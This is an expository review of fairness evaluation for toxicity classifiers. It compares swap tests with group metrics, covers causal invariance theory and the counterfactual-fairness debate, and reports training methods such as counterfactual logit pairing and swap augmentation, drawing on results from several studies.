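Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how much data it takes to establish a gap between two groups, using Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value. In the worst case, where the variance is as large as possible, a tester would need 11,903 examples, split equally between the groups, to conclude with 95% confidence that a 5-point difference in accuracy is real. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the same formula gives about 1,300. The method is conservative, since its 95% intervals contained the true gap in every one of Ethayarajh's trials, even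 with samples of only 100. Still, 1,300 is far more than the 83 comments about Jewish people in the calibration test.

Adding up gaps over many groups makes the problem worse, because gaps can't be negative and so chance differences don't cancel out. Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 0.10 for each of three groups, and the test set has 50 harmless comments about each group. The expected FPED is about 0.10, even though the true rates are equal. With ten such groups, it would be about 0.33.

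Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary measure they examined, including the average distance from the mean and the difference between the best and worst groups. For the variance across groups they could calculate it exactly:

expected variance = true variance + average of σ_g²,

where σ_g is the standard error of the rate for group g. The tester can estimate the last term and subtract it.

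Confidence intervals don't automatically fix this. Many papers use the bootstrap, which draws samples from the test set at random, with replacement, and recalculates the metric each time. This resampling adds chance variation to that already in the test set. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting σ_g² once didn't improve the intervals. Subtracting roughly twice as much, to allow for the resampling as well, raised coverage to 99.7%. On census data, the ordinary intervals indicated that a model predicting income had different TPRs by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included zero.

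The calibration results for Civil Comments show signs of the same bias. The ECE for comments about black people exceeded the background's by 0.085, with a bootstrap interval from 0.077 to 0.180. An estimate so close to the bottom of its interval suggests that resampling inflated the values. The paper treats a gap as significant if its interval excludes zero, but an upward bias can push the interval above zero even when there is no true gap.

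Another common response is to leave small groups out. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* reports no results for groups with fewer than 50 test comments, including Hindus and atheists. Lum and colleagues object that leaving groups out can further marginalize already marginalized groups, because nobody then checks how the model treats them.

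## When swap tests and group metrics agree, and when they conflict

Suppose a classifier ignores identity terms and flags every comment that contains an insult. The test set has 900 harmless comments about each of two groups, A and B. Of these, 90 comments about group A and 18 about group B quote an insult, usually to complain about it. Swapping the identity terms never changes a score, so the CTF gap is zero. But the FPR is 90/900 = 10% for group A and 18/900 = 2% for group B.

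Most other group metrics also show a gap. If we add 100 toxic comments about each group, all containing insults, the classifier catches every one, so the TPRs are equal. But it flags 19.0% of all comments about group A and 11.8% of those about group B, which violates demographic parity. Of the comments it flags, 53% of those about group A are toxic, compared with 85% of those about group B, so a flag is much less reliable for group A.

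Garg and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which two identity terms never appear in the same contexts. Suppose "gay" occurs only in comments about marriage and "Muslim" only in comments about immigration. A classifier that labels all of these comments correctly satisfies equalized odds, but it could still flag every harmless comment about a Muslim wedding. Equalized odds misses this error because the data contain no such comments. A swap test creates them by replacing "gay" with "Muslim" in the marriage comments, which reveals the error.

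Both cases become clearer if the FPR gap is split in two. Let F(x, A) be 1 if the classifier flags comment x when it names group A, and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over harmless comments,

FPR_A − FPR_B = [average of F(x, A) − F(x, B) over A's comments] + [average of F(x, B) over A's comments − average of F(x, B) over B's comments].

The first bracket is the effect of the swap, and the second is the effect of every other difference between comments about the two groups. A swap test measures only the first bracket, while a group metric measures only the sum. In the first example, the brackets are 0 and 8 percentage points. In the example from Garg and colleagues, with A as the gay comments, they are −100 and +100, which cancel.

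If every text in the test set appears once with each group, as in HateCheck's templates, the second bracket is zero. The FPR gap between two groups then can't exceed the share of harmless templates whose predicted label flips when the group is swapped. With ordinary comments, a classifier that passes the swap test has equal FPRs only if the second bracket is small. Causal theory gives some conditions under which it should be small.

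### Counterfactual invariance and Theorem 3.2

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a text X, a label Y and a variable Z that should not influence the prediction, such as the group a comment mentions. They write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

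f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

This requires more than a word swap does, because X(z) also includes other changes the writer might have made. If a comment had been about Christians instead of Muslims, for example, its writer might also have written "church" instead of "mosque".

The text has up to three parts: one that Z doesn't affect, one that Z affects but that is irrelevant to the label, and one that Z affects and that is relevant to the label. An invariant predictor can use only the first part, W. Its predictions can therefore be related to Z only if W is, which depends on how the data were generated.

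In anti-causal data, the label causes the text. For example, a film reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, and Z is the film's genre. In causal data, the text causes the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment.

In either structure, Y and Z can also be associated for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. Confounding means they share a cause. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also give more helpful votes. Selection means an item's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Y and Z. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings.

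Theorem 3.2 gives the consequence of invariance in each structure:

| Structure | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Equalized odds |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | Demographic parity |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | Equalized odds |

"Purely spurious" means, roughly, that the text has no third part, so nothing in the text both depends on Z and affects the label.

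In the anti-causal case, the rating shapes W, and genre is related to W only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, W contains no information about genre, so neither does the prediction. In the confounded causal case, the type of product links sentiment to votes but not to W, so the prediction is unrelated to sentiment overall, which is demographic parity. The prediction can still be related to sentiment among reviews with the same number of votes, so equalized odds may not hold. For example, if a review got many votes without a generous book-buying audience, its text was probably good.

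The theorem assumes that W has no other link to Z, so the example of the quoted insults doesn't contradict it. In that example, swapping the group's name doesn't change the quoted insult, yet harmless comments about group A contain one five times as often. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. One could also argue that comments about group A quote more insults because people insult group A more. In that case, a true counterfactual would remove some of the quotations, and the classifier isn't invariant in the theorem's sense even though its CTF gap is zero. On either reading, passing a swap test is not enough for the theorem to apply.

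### Why equal rates do not prove invariance

An invariant predictor must satisfy the matching group metric, but satisfying the metric does not guarantee invariance, because the metric describes averages over many texts and invariance is a property of each text. Veitch and colleagues call the metric a necessary but not sufficient signature of invariance.

A classifier can flag comments about two groups at the same rate and still change many of its labels when the groups are swapped. In the simplest example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), an outcome depends on one binary variable and on chance, and has the same distribution for both values of the variable. Applied to a classifier that flags 50% of comments about each group, the paper's formula allows anywhere from 0% to 100% of labels to change after a swap. If the classifier flags 10% for each group, the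 range is 0% to 20%. At the upper end of either range, every comment flagged in one version passes in the other. The paper proves more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often the outcome changes.

The practical lesson is to run the swap test itself where possible, because group metrics give only indirect evidence of what it measures directly. Veitch and colleagues were interested in cases where nobody can produce the counterfactual text, but with identity terms a tester can produce at least an approximate version.

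### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposed that a prediction about a person should stay the same in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that this standard is more or less equivalent to demographic parity, which is much simpler.

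They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on hidden traits, such as a law student's knowledge, that the causal model treats as independent of race or gender, so its predictions are also independent of race or gender, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the hidden trait. The output has the same distribution in every group, so it meets the independence requirement. A new predictor that returns this "trait" doesn't change when the group changes, so it counts as counterfactually fair.

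Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second half. Silva, who helped write the 2017 paper, says that it confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. The counterexample uses a measurement X that follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ that may differ between the groups. The predictor is

Ŷ = (X − μ) / σ, using the mean and standard deviation of the person's own group.

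The prediction Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Suppose someone has Ŷ = 2. Had they belonged to the other group, their prediction would have averaged 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's actual measurements and those they would have had in the other group. The predictor is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1, because the prediction stays at 2, but unfair if ρ = 0, because it averages zero. Each person belongs to only one group, so we can't determine ρ from any dataset.

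Silva seems right about this. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they choose the causal model. That makes their theorem true as stated but nearly empty, because a claim of fairness should be about the world as it is. Silva accepts the first half in the basic setting, but not when the predictor uses other variables that are associated with group membership without being caused by it. The quoted insults are an example. So neither property implies the other for swap tests on text without further assumptions.

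### Performance in new domains

Veitch and colleagues also connect invariance to one kind of out-of-domain robustness. Theorem 4.2 covers two domains that share a causal structure and have the same proportion of each label. They may differ only in the confounding or selection that links Y and Z. For squared error or cross-entropy loss (a standard training loss for classifiers), the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in the first domain is then also the best invariant predictor in the second, if one of these conditions holds:

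- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The data are causal, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder simply adds to the effect of W on the label without interacting with it.

This guarantee compares invariant predictors only with one another, so a predictor that uses Z could do better in both domains. A second theorem rules this out for the worst possible target domain, but only if the association is purely spurious and no value of Z alone determines the label. The requirement of equal label proportions is also hard to meet in moderation, because forums differ a lot in how much abuse they contain. The theorem also doesn't cover new slang or topics.

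To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT models with a penalty for breaking one of the two signatures. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. The conditional penalty measures the same difference within each label, which pushes the model towards equalized odds. They predicted that each penalty would work on data with the matching causal structure.

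The first experiment used an artificial version of Amazon clothing reviews in which common words carried a signal, Z. For example, "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. The review score was the label, so the data were anti-causal. Reversing the signal in a review flipped 1.4% of predictions with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. A marginal penalty strong enough to work also reduced accuracy much more than the conditional penalty did.

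They then used real reviews, with sentiment as Z, and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The causal task was to predict helpful votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps on both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the anti-causal task. Training for the wrong group metric can therefore worsen swap test results.

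The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. In the training data, the label agreed with sentiment 30% of the time. On causal test data where they agreed 80% of the time, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. The penalized models lost some accuracy on data like their training data because they could no longer use the link. Another task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words are a misleading clue. The conditional penalty again greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but the marginal penalty did not.

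These results support the theory fairly well, but none of the tasks involved toxicity or identity terms. Veitch and colleagues also set the strength of the misleading associations in the review data themselves, so they knew which penalty should work, which a developer working from labelled comments does not know.

### Three sources of biased data

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the scheme to three ways in which a dataset can become biased, each with its own group metric:

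- With measurement error, group membership affects the recorded label but not the true one. Police may record more crimes by one group even though both groups commit equally many. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
- With selection on the label, both the label and the group affect who enters the dataset. Sick people and rich people may both be more likely to have lab tests. The matching metric is equalized odds.
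- With selection on predictors, the group and the other inputs affect who enters. A bank has data only on people who chose to become customers, which may depend on their finances and their group. Here the metric is calibration.

They checked this on census income data, to which they added an invented protected group and each kind of bias in turn. The table shows how far apart the two groups were on each metric, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor:

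| Bias added | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in equalized odds | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the predicted metric is close to zero, so the same predictor would look fair or very unfair depending on which metric an auditor chose.

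The fair predictor was also more accurate than an ordinary one when both were tested on unbiased data. After training on data with selection on the label, its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary predictor. After training on data with measurement error, the figures were 82.0% and 80.3%, both well below the 86.7% of a model trained on unbiased data. The experiment's data were built to satisfy the derivation's assumptions, so the results confirm the derivation but don't show how often real data meet those assumptions.

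Anthis and Veitch state their results as equivalences, so passing the group metric would also establish counterfactual fairness. This is in tension with the warning from Fawkes and Evans because the equivalences rely on an assumption called faithfulness, under which causal effects never cancel out exactly. That assumption may be reasonable for a classifier nobody has tuned for fairness. It is much less safe for one trained to equalize a group metric, because training can do so by making effects cancel.

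### Which structure fits toxicity labels?

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) classifies language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. A task is causal if people annotate finished text, because the text then causes the label. It is anti-causal if writers declare an intent before writing, because the label then causes the text. By this rule, the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data are causal, since raters labeled existing comments. HateCheck is closer to anti-causal because its creators decided what each test should contain before writing the sentences.

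Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, use a causal graph for toxicity data that adds a step in which the writer's intent shapes the whole comment. Annotators then label what they read. Someone who sets out to attack Muslims will write both "Muslims" and hostile language. Intent therefore links the identity term to the rest of the comment, so W is related to Z, and Theorem 3.2 does not guarantee demographic parity or equalized odds.

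Selection on predictors is the closest match among the three cases in Anthis and Veitch. There too, the group is associated with the rest of the input, which determines the label. The match is loose because they assume that nothing else in the model causes group membership, but the reasoning still applies. If the rest of a comment determines how likely it is to be toxic, a score that estimates this probability well will be equally reliable for every group. The insult detector at the start of this section doesn't estimate it well because it can't tell a quoted insult from a direct one.

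Calibration and equalized odds generally conflict in data like Civil Comments, so we should expect even a very good classifier that ignores identity terms to have a higher false positive rate for groups that attract more abuse. An auditor who finds this gap can't conclude from it alone that the classifier is reacting to the group's name.

The toxicity labels also contain measurement error. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But demographic parity would be the right standard only if comments about every group were in truth equally toxic, and the large differences between groups in Civil Comments came entirely from the raters. Part of those differences may come from the raters,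 but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

### Asymmetric pairs and "purely spurious"

For causal data, the guarantee about new domains requires a purely spurious association. Asymmetric pairs violate that condition. In "That's so gay", the identity term depends on Z and also makes the sentence toxic, so it belongs to the third part of the text, which the condition assumes is absent.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the same distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, while the word "not" is often necessary to determine the label, though it isn't sufficient. They argue that many of the features researchers call spurious are necessary, and that removing them from a model's internal representation significantly hurts its performance. An identity term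 can be either, since "gay" is irrelevant to the label of "Some people are gay" but necessary for that of "That's so gay".

Someone has to judge from the sentences whether changing a word would change the correct label, because word counts can't show this. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would never change the label, and that a word can affect the label without correlating with it.

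In their error analysis, Garg and colleagues compared their ordinary model with one they had trained heavily to give counterfactual pairs the same output. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the second model missed 83 that the first had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had asymmetric counterfactuals. The second model also caught 20 that the first had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

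Instead of full invariance, Bansal and Sharma propose estimating how much a word really affects the label and training the classifier so that the word changes its output by that amount. In the simplest version, the target is one average effect per word, so the classifier learns the same effect for "gay" in a neutral sentence as in an insult. They note that a developer can set the target to zero for fairness, but this brings back the original problem with asymmetric pairs.

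### What happens in trained models

In one small comparison, the two kinds of fairness improved together. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, trained three BERT toxicity classifiers. One had ordinary training, one learned to treat sentences alike when they differed only in identity terms, and one had to reach a balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and the share of harmless comments passed) of at least 95% on the training comments for each of six groups. Consistency is the share of comments whose label stays the same whichever identity term they contain:

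| Training | Balanced accuracy | Consistency | Average difference between minority groups and overall balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 49.7% | 6.0 points |
| Individual fairness | 88.3% | 73.6% | 4.5 points |
| Group fairness | 88.3% | 72.3% | 4.6 points |

Training for either goal improved both by almost the same amount. This would make sense if the ordinary model's response to identity terms caused much of the difference between groups, so that the two bracketed terms of the FPR gap mostly had the same sign. With either method, more than a quarter of comments still changed label for some identity term. Balanced accuracy can also hide differences between groups, because unusually few misses can offset a group's excess false positives.

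Image classifiers provide a counterexample. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited photographs of faces to change features associated with sex, such as facial hair and jawline, and had people discard the bad edits. For one dataset, where the task was to recognise blond hair, they kept 230 images. They also edited hair length, which goes along with sex in the photographs but which those features don't cause:

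| Training | Labels changed by editing sex | Equalized odds gap | Labels changed by editing hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Penalty for different outputs on the two versions | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Copying an ordinary model's average output on the two versions | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

The penalty cut label changes by three quarters but made group fairness slightly worse. The same happened on a second set of faces. Jung and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer use sex as a shortcut relies more on hair length. They prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's sensitivity to such a feature sets an upper limit on its equalized odds gap. Their third method reduced that sensitivity and closed most of the gap, though accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. A text classifier trained to ignore "gay" and "Muslim" could similarly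 come to rely more on dialect, topic or quoted insults, which a swap test doesn't change.

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked 24 machine learning practitioners which of the three toxicity classifiers they would deploy. After seeing only accuracy figures, 88% chose the ordinary model. After seeing results by group, 50% chose the model trained for group fairness and 42% chose the ordinary one. After seeing sentences with the identity term swapped, 67% chose the model trained for individual fairness. The two fairness-trained models were almost identical on every measure in the table, which means much of the preference between them came from which test the practitioners had just seen.

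## Training a classifier to ignore identity swaps

Garg and colleagues tried three ways of training a toxicity classifier so that swapping identity terms no longer changes its score: blindness, swap augmentation and counterfactual logit pairing. All three need a list of identity terms.

Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the CTF gap for those terms is always zero. The classifier's input still shows that a comment names a group, but not which one, so "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" get the same score.

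Swap augmentation keeps the original comments and adds copies that have a different identity term but the same label. This weakens the link between a word and toxicity but may not remove it. Suppose there are 35 equally common terms, each comment contains one of them, and 58% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% for every other term. If each comment gets one copy with a randomly chosen different term, 34% of the comments with "gay" will be toxic, compared with about 11% for the other terms. A model can still lower its training error by treating "gay" as evidence of toxicity.

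Counterfactual logit pairing changes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|, summed over the training comments x.

J is the ordinary loss for giving comment x the score f(x) when its label is y. In the second term, the penalty, g(x) is the logit of the score, x′ is a copy of x with the identity term swapped, and E is the average over possible copies. Garg and colleagues drew one random copy per comment to save computation. They adapted the penalty from a defence against adversarial examples.

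The number λ (lambda) sets how much a difference within a pair counts relative to a wrong label, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The scores 0.98 for "gay" and 0.02 for "straight" have logits of 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary loss for scoring a harmless sentence at 0.98 is 3.9. The penalty for this pair is twice that loss with λ = 1 and a tenth of it with λ = 0.05.

### The experiment on Wikipedia comments

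Garg and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, a fairly simple design that detects short patterns of words, on the 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results. Of their 50 identity terms, they used 35 in training and held out 12 to test whether the effect carried over to new terms. They used the other three, which were two-word phrases, only in testing.

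They measured fairness on private comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common. For the CTF gap they used only comments of up to ten words, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. The group gaps are average differences between pairs of identity terms at a threshold of 0.5. (The paper gives the gap in true negative rates, which is the same number as the FPR gap.)

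| Training | CTF gap, training terms | CTF gap, held-out terms | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swap augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

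Both CTF columns cover non-toxic comments. AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, though errors of this kind barely affect AUC.

Pairing at λ = 1 almost eliminated the CTF gap for the training terms and more than halved the FPR gap, but the TPR gap grew by about a quarter. Blindness had similar effects. The mild penalty, λ = 0.05, halved the CTF gap and slightly improved both group gaps. The two group gaps add up to 0.166 for ordinary training, 0.143 for λ = 1 and 0.136 for λ = 0.05, so the mild penalty did best by this total. But the total treats missing an attack and wrongly flagging a harmless comment as equally bad, and a site may well consider one worse than the other. The paper doesn't report how much the ten runs varied, so a change from 0.082 to 0.078 could be noise.

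Swap augmentation helped surprisingly little. It left the score for "Some people are gay" at 0.82, and the CTF gap on harmless template sentences rose from 0.180 to 0.226. Pairing at λ = 5 gave all five "Some people are ..." sentences scores of 0.13 or 0.14.

### Why the model misses more attacks

Asymmetric pairs account for only 27 of the 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and the λ = 5 model missed. The fixed threshold is one likely cause of the other 56. The ordinary model counted identity words as evidence of toxicity, which pushed some real attacks above 0.5 along with some harmless comments. Without that evidence, both kinds of comment get lower scores, so FPR and TPR fall together. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed attacks and produce more false positives, but Garg and colleagues report rates only at 0.5.

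Lower TPRs widen the gap between groups only if some groups lose more than others, which would happen if people use some groups' names as insults more often. This is a guess, because the published figures don't break the losses down by term.

### Why the effect spread to toxic comments but not to new terms

Garg and colleagues expected most asymmetric pairs to come from toxic comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic ones. This was meant to teach the model to treat groups alike in non-toxic comments while still letting it distinguish them in toxic ones. But the penalty largely removed the distinction in toxic comments too. With λ = 1, the CTF gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, not much above the 0.010 they got by penalizing all comments.

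The reason seems to lie in the lists of numbers that represent words in the network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between identity terms was 0.25 in the ordinary model and 0.87 after pairing at λ = 5. It still reached 0.81 when the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments. Training had reduced the penalty by making the words nearly interchangeable, and because each word has the same list in every comment, this change affects toxic comments too.

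This probably also explains the results for held-out terms. Pairing at λ = 1 cut the CTF gap by 95% for the training terms but only 8% for the held-out ones, from 0.091 to 0.084. Making the representations of "gay" and "straight" more similar does not change the representation of a word that was never swapped in training.

Like blindness, pairing gives identity terms a shared score, but a better one. The paired model gave an identity term on its own an average toxicity of 0.12, while the blind model gave the placeholder on its own 0.54. The paired model therefore doesn't wrongly flag "Some people are straight" as toxic, as the blind model does.

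### A longer list of terms

If training works only for the terms on the list, the obvious remedy is to lengthen the list. Wadhwa and colleagues used word embeddings to extend their ten known pairs, then used the longer list for both augmentation and pairing. Their augmentation adds copies with terms replaced, copies with terms hidden behind a placeholder, and copies with pairs of terms exchanged. Their pairing loss penalizes differences between a comment and its copies, with λ₁ for the copy with replaced terms and λ₂ for the copy with hidden terms.

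They trained convolutional networks on the same Kaggle collection, counting a comment as toxic if it had any of six labels such as "threat" or "insult". The pairing rows use λ₁ = λ₂ = 1:

| Training | CTF gap | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0084 | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| Augmentation, ten known pairs | 0.0086 | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Augmentation, extended list | 0.0045 | 85.2% | 91.4% |
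| Pairing, ten known pairs | 0.0057 | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| Pairing, extended list | 0.0008 | 73.3% | 94.6% |

All the CTF gaps here come from swaps based on the extended list, so the models trained on ten pairs were tested on many terms outside those pairs. In those models, pairing cut the gap by a third and augmentation didn't reduce it. Pairing on the extended list cut the gap by 90%, but that model was tested only on terms from the list it was trained on.

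Pairing again made the classifier more lenient. The share of harmless comments it passed rose by 2 percentage points, but the share of toxic comments it caught fell by 9 points, and AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.949. Augmentation had the opposite effect, catching more toxic comments but passing fewer harmless ones. Wadhwa and colleagues say that the methods don't harm overall accuracy, but this is true only because over 90% of the comments are harmless. They don't report gaps between groups.

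### Dutch hate speech

Bauer and colleagues applied swap augmentation to Dutch in 2025. The augmentation made predictions much more consistent on harmless text but less consistent on toxic text.

Their data were posts from Dutch platforms between 2018 and 2020, which annotators had labelled appropriate, inappropriate, offensive or violent. A translated English word list would have missed groups such as Moroccans, a large minority in the Netherlands, so they compiled 85 Dutch terms by hand and found 2,649 posts containing at least one. They made swapped copies of these posts in four ways:

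- A large language model chose the replacement freely (15,175 copies).
- A large language model chose it from the list of 85 terms (21,562).
- A program tried every term and kept the copies that GPT-2 rated at least as likely as the original (49,104).
- A dictionary replaced each term with one from the same category and part of speech (20,393).

They started from BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT already trained to detect hate speech, and trained it further on each set of copies. They built 2,890 test sentences by filling 34 short templates, such as "hug ___" and "destroy ___", with each of the 85 terms. Half of the templates were toxic. They counted both offensive and violent predictions as toxic. Their CTF measure compares predicted labels, not scores, so it is closer to a flip rate.

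| Copies from | CTF, harmless | CTF, toxic | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Accuracy on real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 75% |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 79% |
| Language model, list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 77% |
| GPT-2 filter | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 79% |

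On toxic templates about religion, CTF rose from 0.02 to between 0.20 and 0.25. Skin colour was the only category in which all four sets of copies improved the result on toxic templates.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic copies added noise to the training data. Another explanation is that the baseline flagged too much. It caught 91% of the offensive posts but recognized only 72% of the appropriate ones. Such a model gives toxic templates the same label for nearly every group because it flags almost all of them. After the extra training, it caught only 80% or 81% of the offensive posts and recognized 81% to 84% of the appropriate ones. Because it flagged fewer posts, more toxic templates presumably ended up near the borderline, where changing the group can change the label. The study also had no control model with the same amount of extra training on unswapped posts, so some of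 the changes may not be due to swapping.

The improvement in the group metrics is limited evidence of greater fairness, because the metrics appear to be computed on the same templates and so reflect only the effect of the swap. The equalized odds difference is usually defined as the larger of the FPR gap and the TPR gap, so it can fall when the FPR gap disappears even if the TPR gap doesn't shrink. The results are consistent with this. In all four retrained models, the demographic parity difference is almost exactly half the equalized odds difference, as it would be if the groups now differed only on the toxic half of the templates.

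### Gender swaps and gaps in real comments

To find out whether swap augmentation narrows group gaps in ordinary text, the tester has to measure them on comments that people actually wrote. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, did this with Civil Comments texts about women and men. They trained BERT five times with each method and measured both the gap between real comments about the two groups and the effect of swapping gender within a comment. They also tried undersampling, which removes training examples from overrepresented groups. The figures are percentage points for women minus men:

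| Training | Toxic comments caught: group gap | Toxic comments caught: swap effect | Harmless comments passed: group gap | Harmless comments passed: swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Swap augmentation | −2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Undersampling | +1.6 | +4.6 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Both | −1.7 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The ordinary model caught a smaller share of toxic comments about women than about men, yet changing a comment's gendered words from male to female made the model more likely to catch it. The rest of the wording must have made attacks on women harder to detect, and the gendered words partly offset this. Swap augmentation removed most of the swap effect but left the group gaps about the same. Undersampling narrowed the group gaps but roughly doubled the swap effects.

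Combining the two methods reduced both kinds of gap. The result is least certain for the group gap on toxic comments, where the standard deviation across runs was 1.9 points, larger than the remaining gap.

A classifier that ignores gender terms can still have a gap between groups for the same reason. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, then set the weights of all gendered words to zero. Swapping gendered words no longer changed the model's predictions, but its true positive rate still differed between women and men for most of the 28 occupations.

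### Choosing which pairs to train on

Some later methods leave out pairs whose labels might differ. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied the pairing penalty only to copies that passed their GPT-2 filter. They tested this method with BERT on about 27,000 posts from Gab, a social network, and 11,000 from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured differences between groups by the standard deviation of an error rate across groups, in percentage points. They calculated false positive rates (FPRs) on harmless *New York Times* sentences. The F1 score balances missed hate speech against false alarms.

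| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: TPR spread | Gab: FPR spread | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: TPR spread | Stormfront: FPR spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 38.3 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 40.8 | 11.5 |
| Pairing on non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 39.6 | 7.7 | 77.6 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| Pairing with random words | 66.5 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 80.6 | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Pairing with the filter | 73.3 | 37.5 | 2.4 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 2.0 |

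The filter gave the best F1 on Stormfront and matched ordinary training on Gab. It sharply reduced the FPR spread on both datasets but hardly changed the TPR spread. On Stormfront, replacing the identity term with a random word worked nearly as well, so careful selection of pairs may account for only part of the benefit there. One of the paper's comparisons also looks wrong. Masking the identity terms should reduce the CTF gap on template sentences to zero, but the published figures for the masked model are identical to those for ordinary BERT.

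The filter did not preserve the distinctions it was meant to. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the work that used a simpler network, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) expected a fair model to keep a higher CTF gap on stereotypes, where the group matters. Instead, the gap fell from 0.50 to 0.04, the same level as on ordinary templates. The 2021 paper tests on the same stereotypes but presents a low gap there as a good result.

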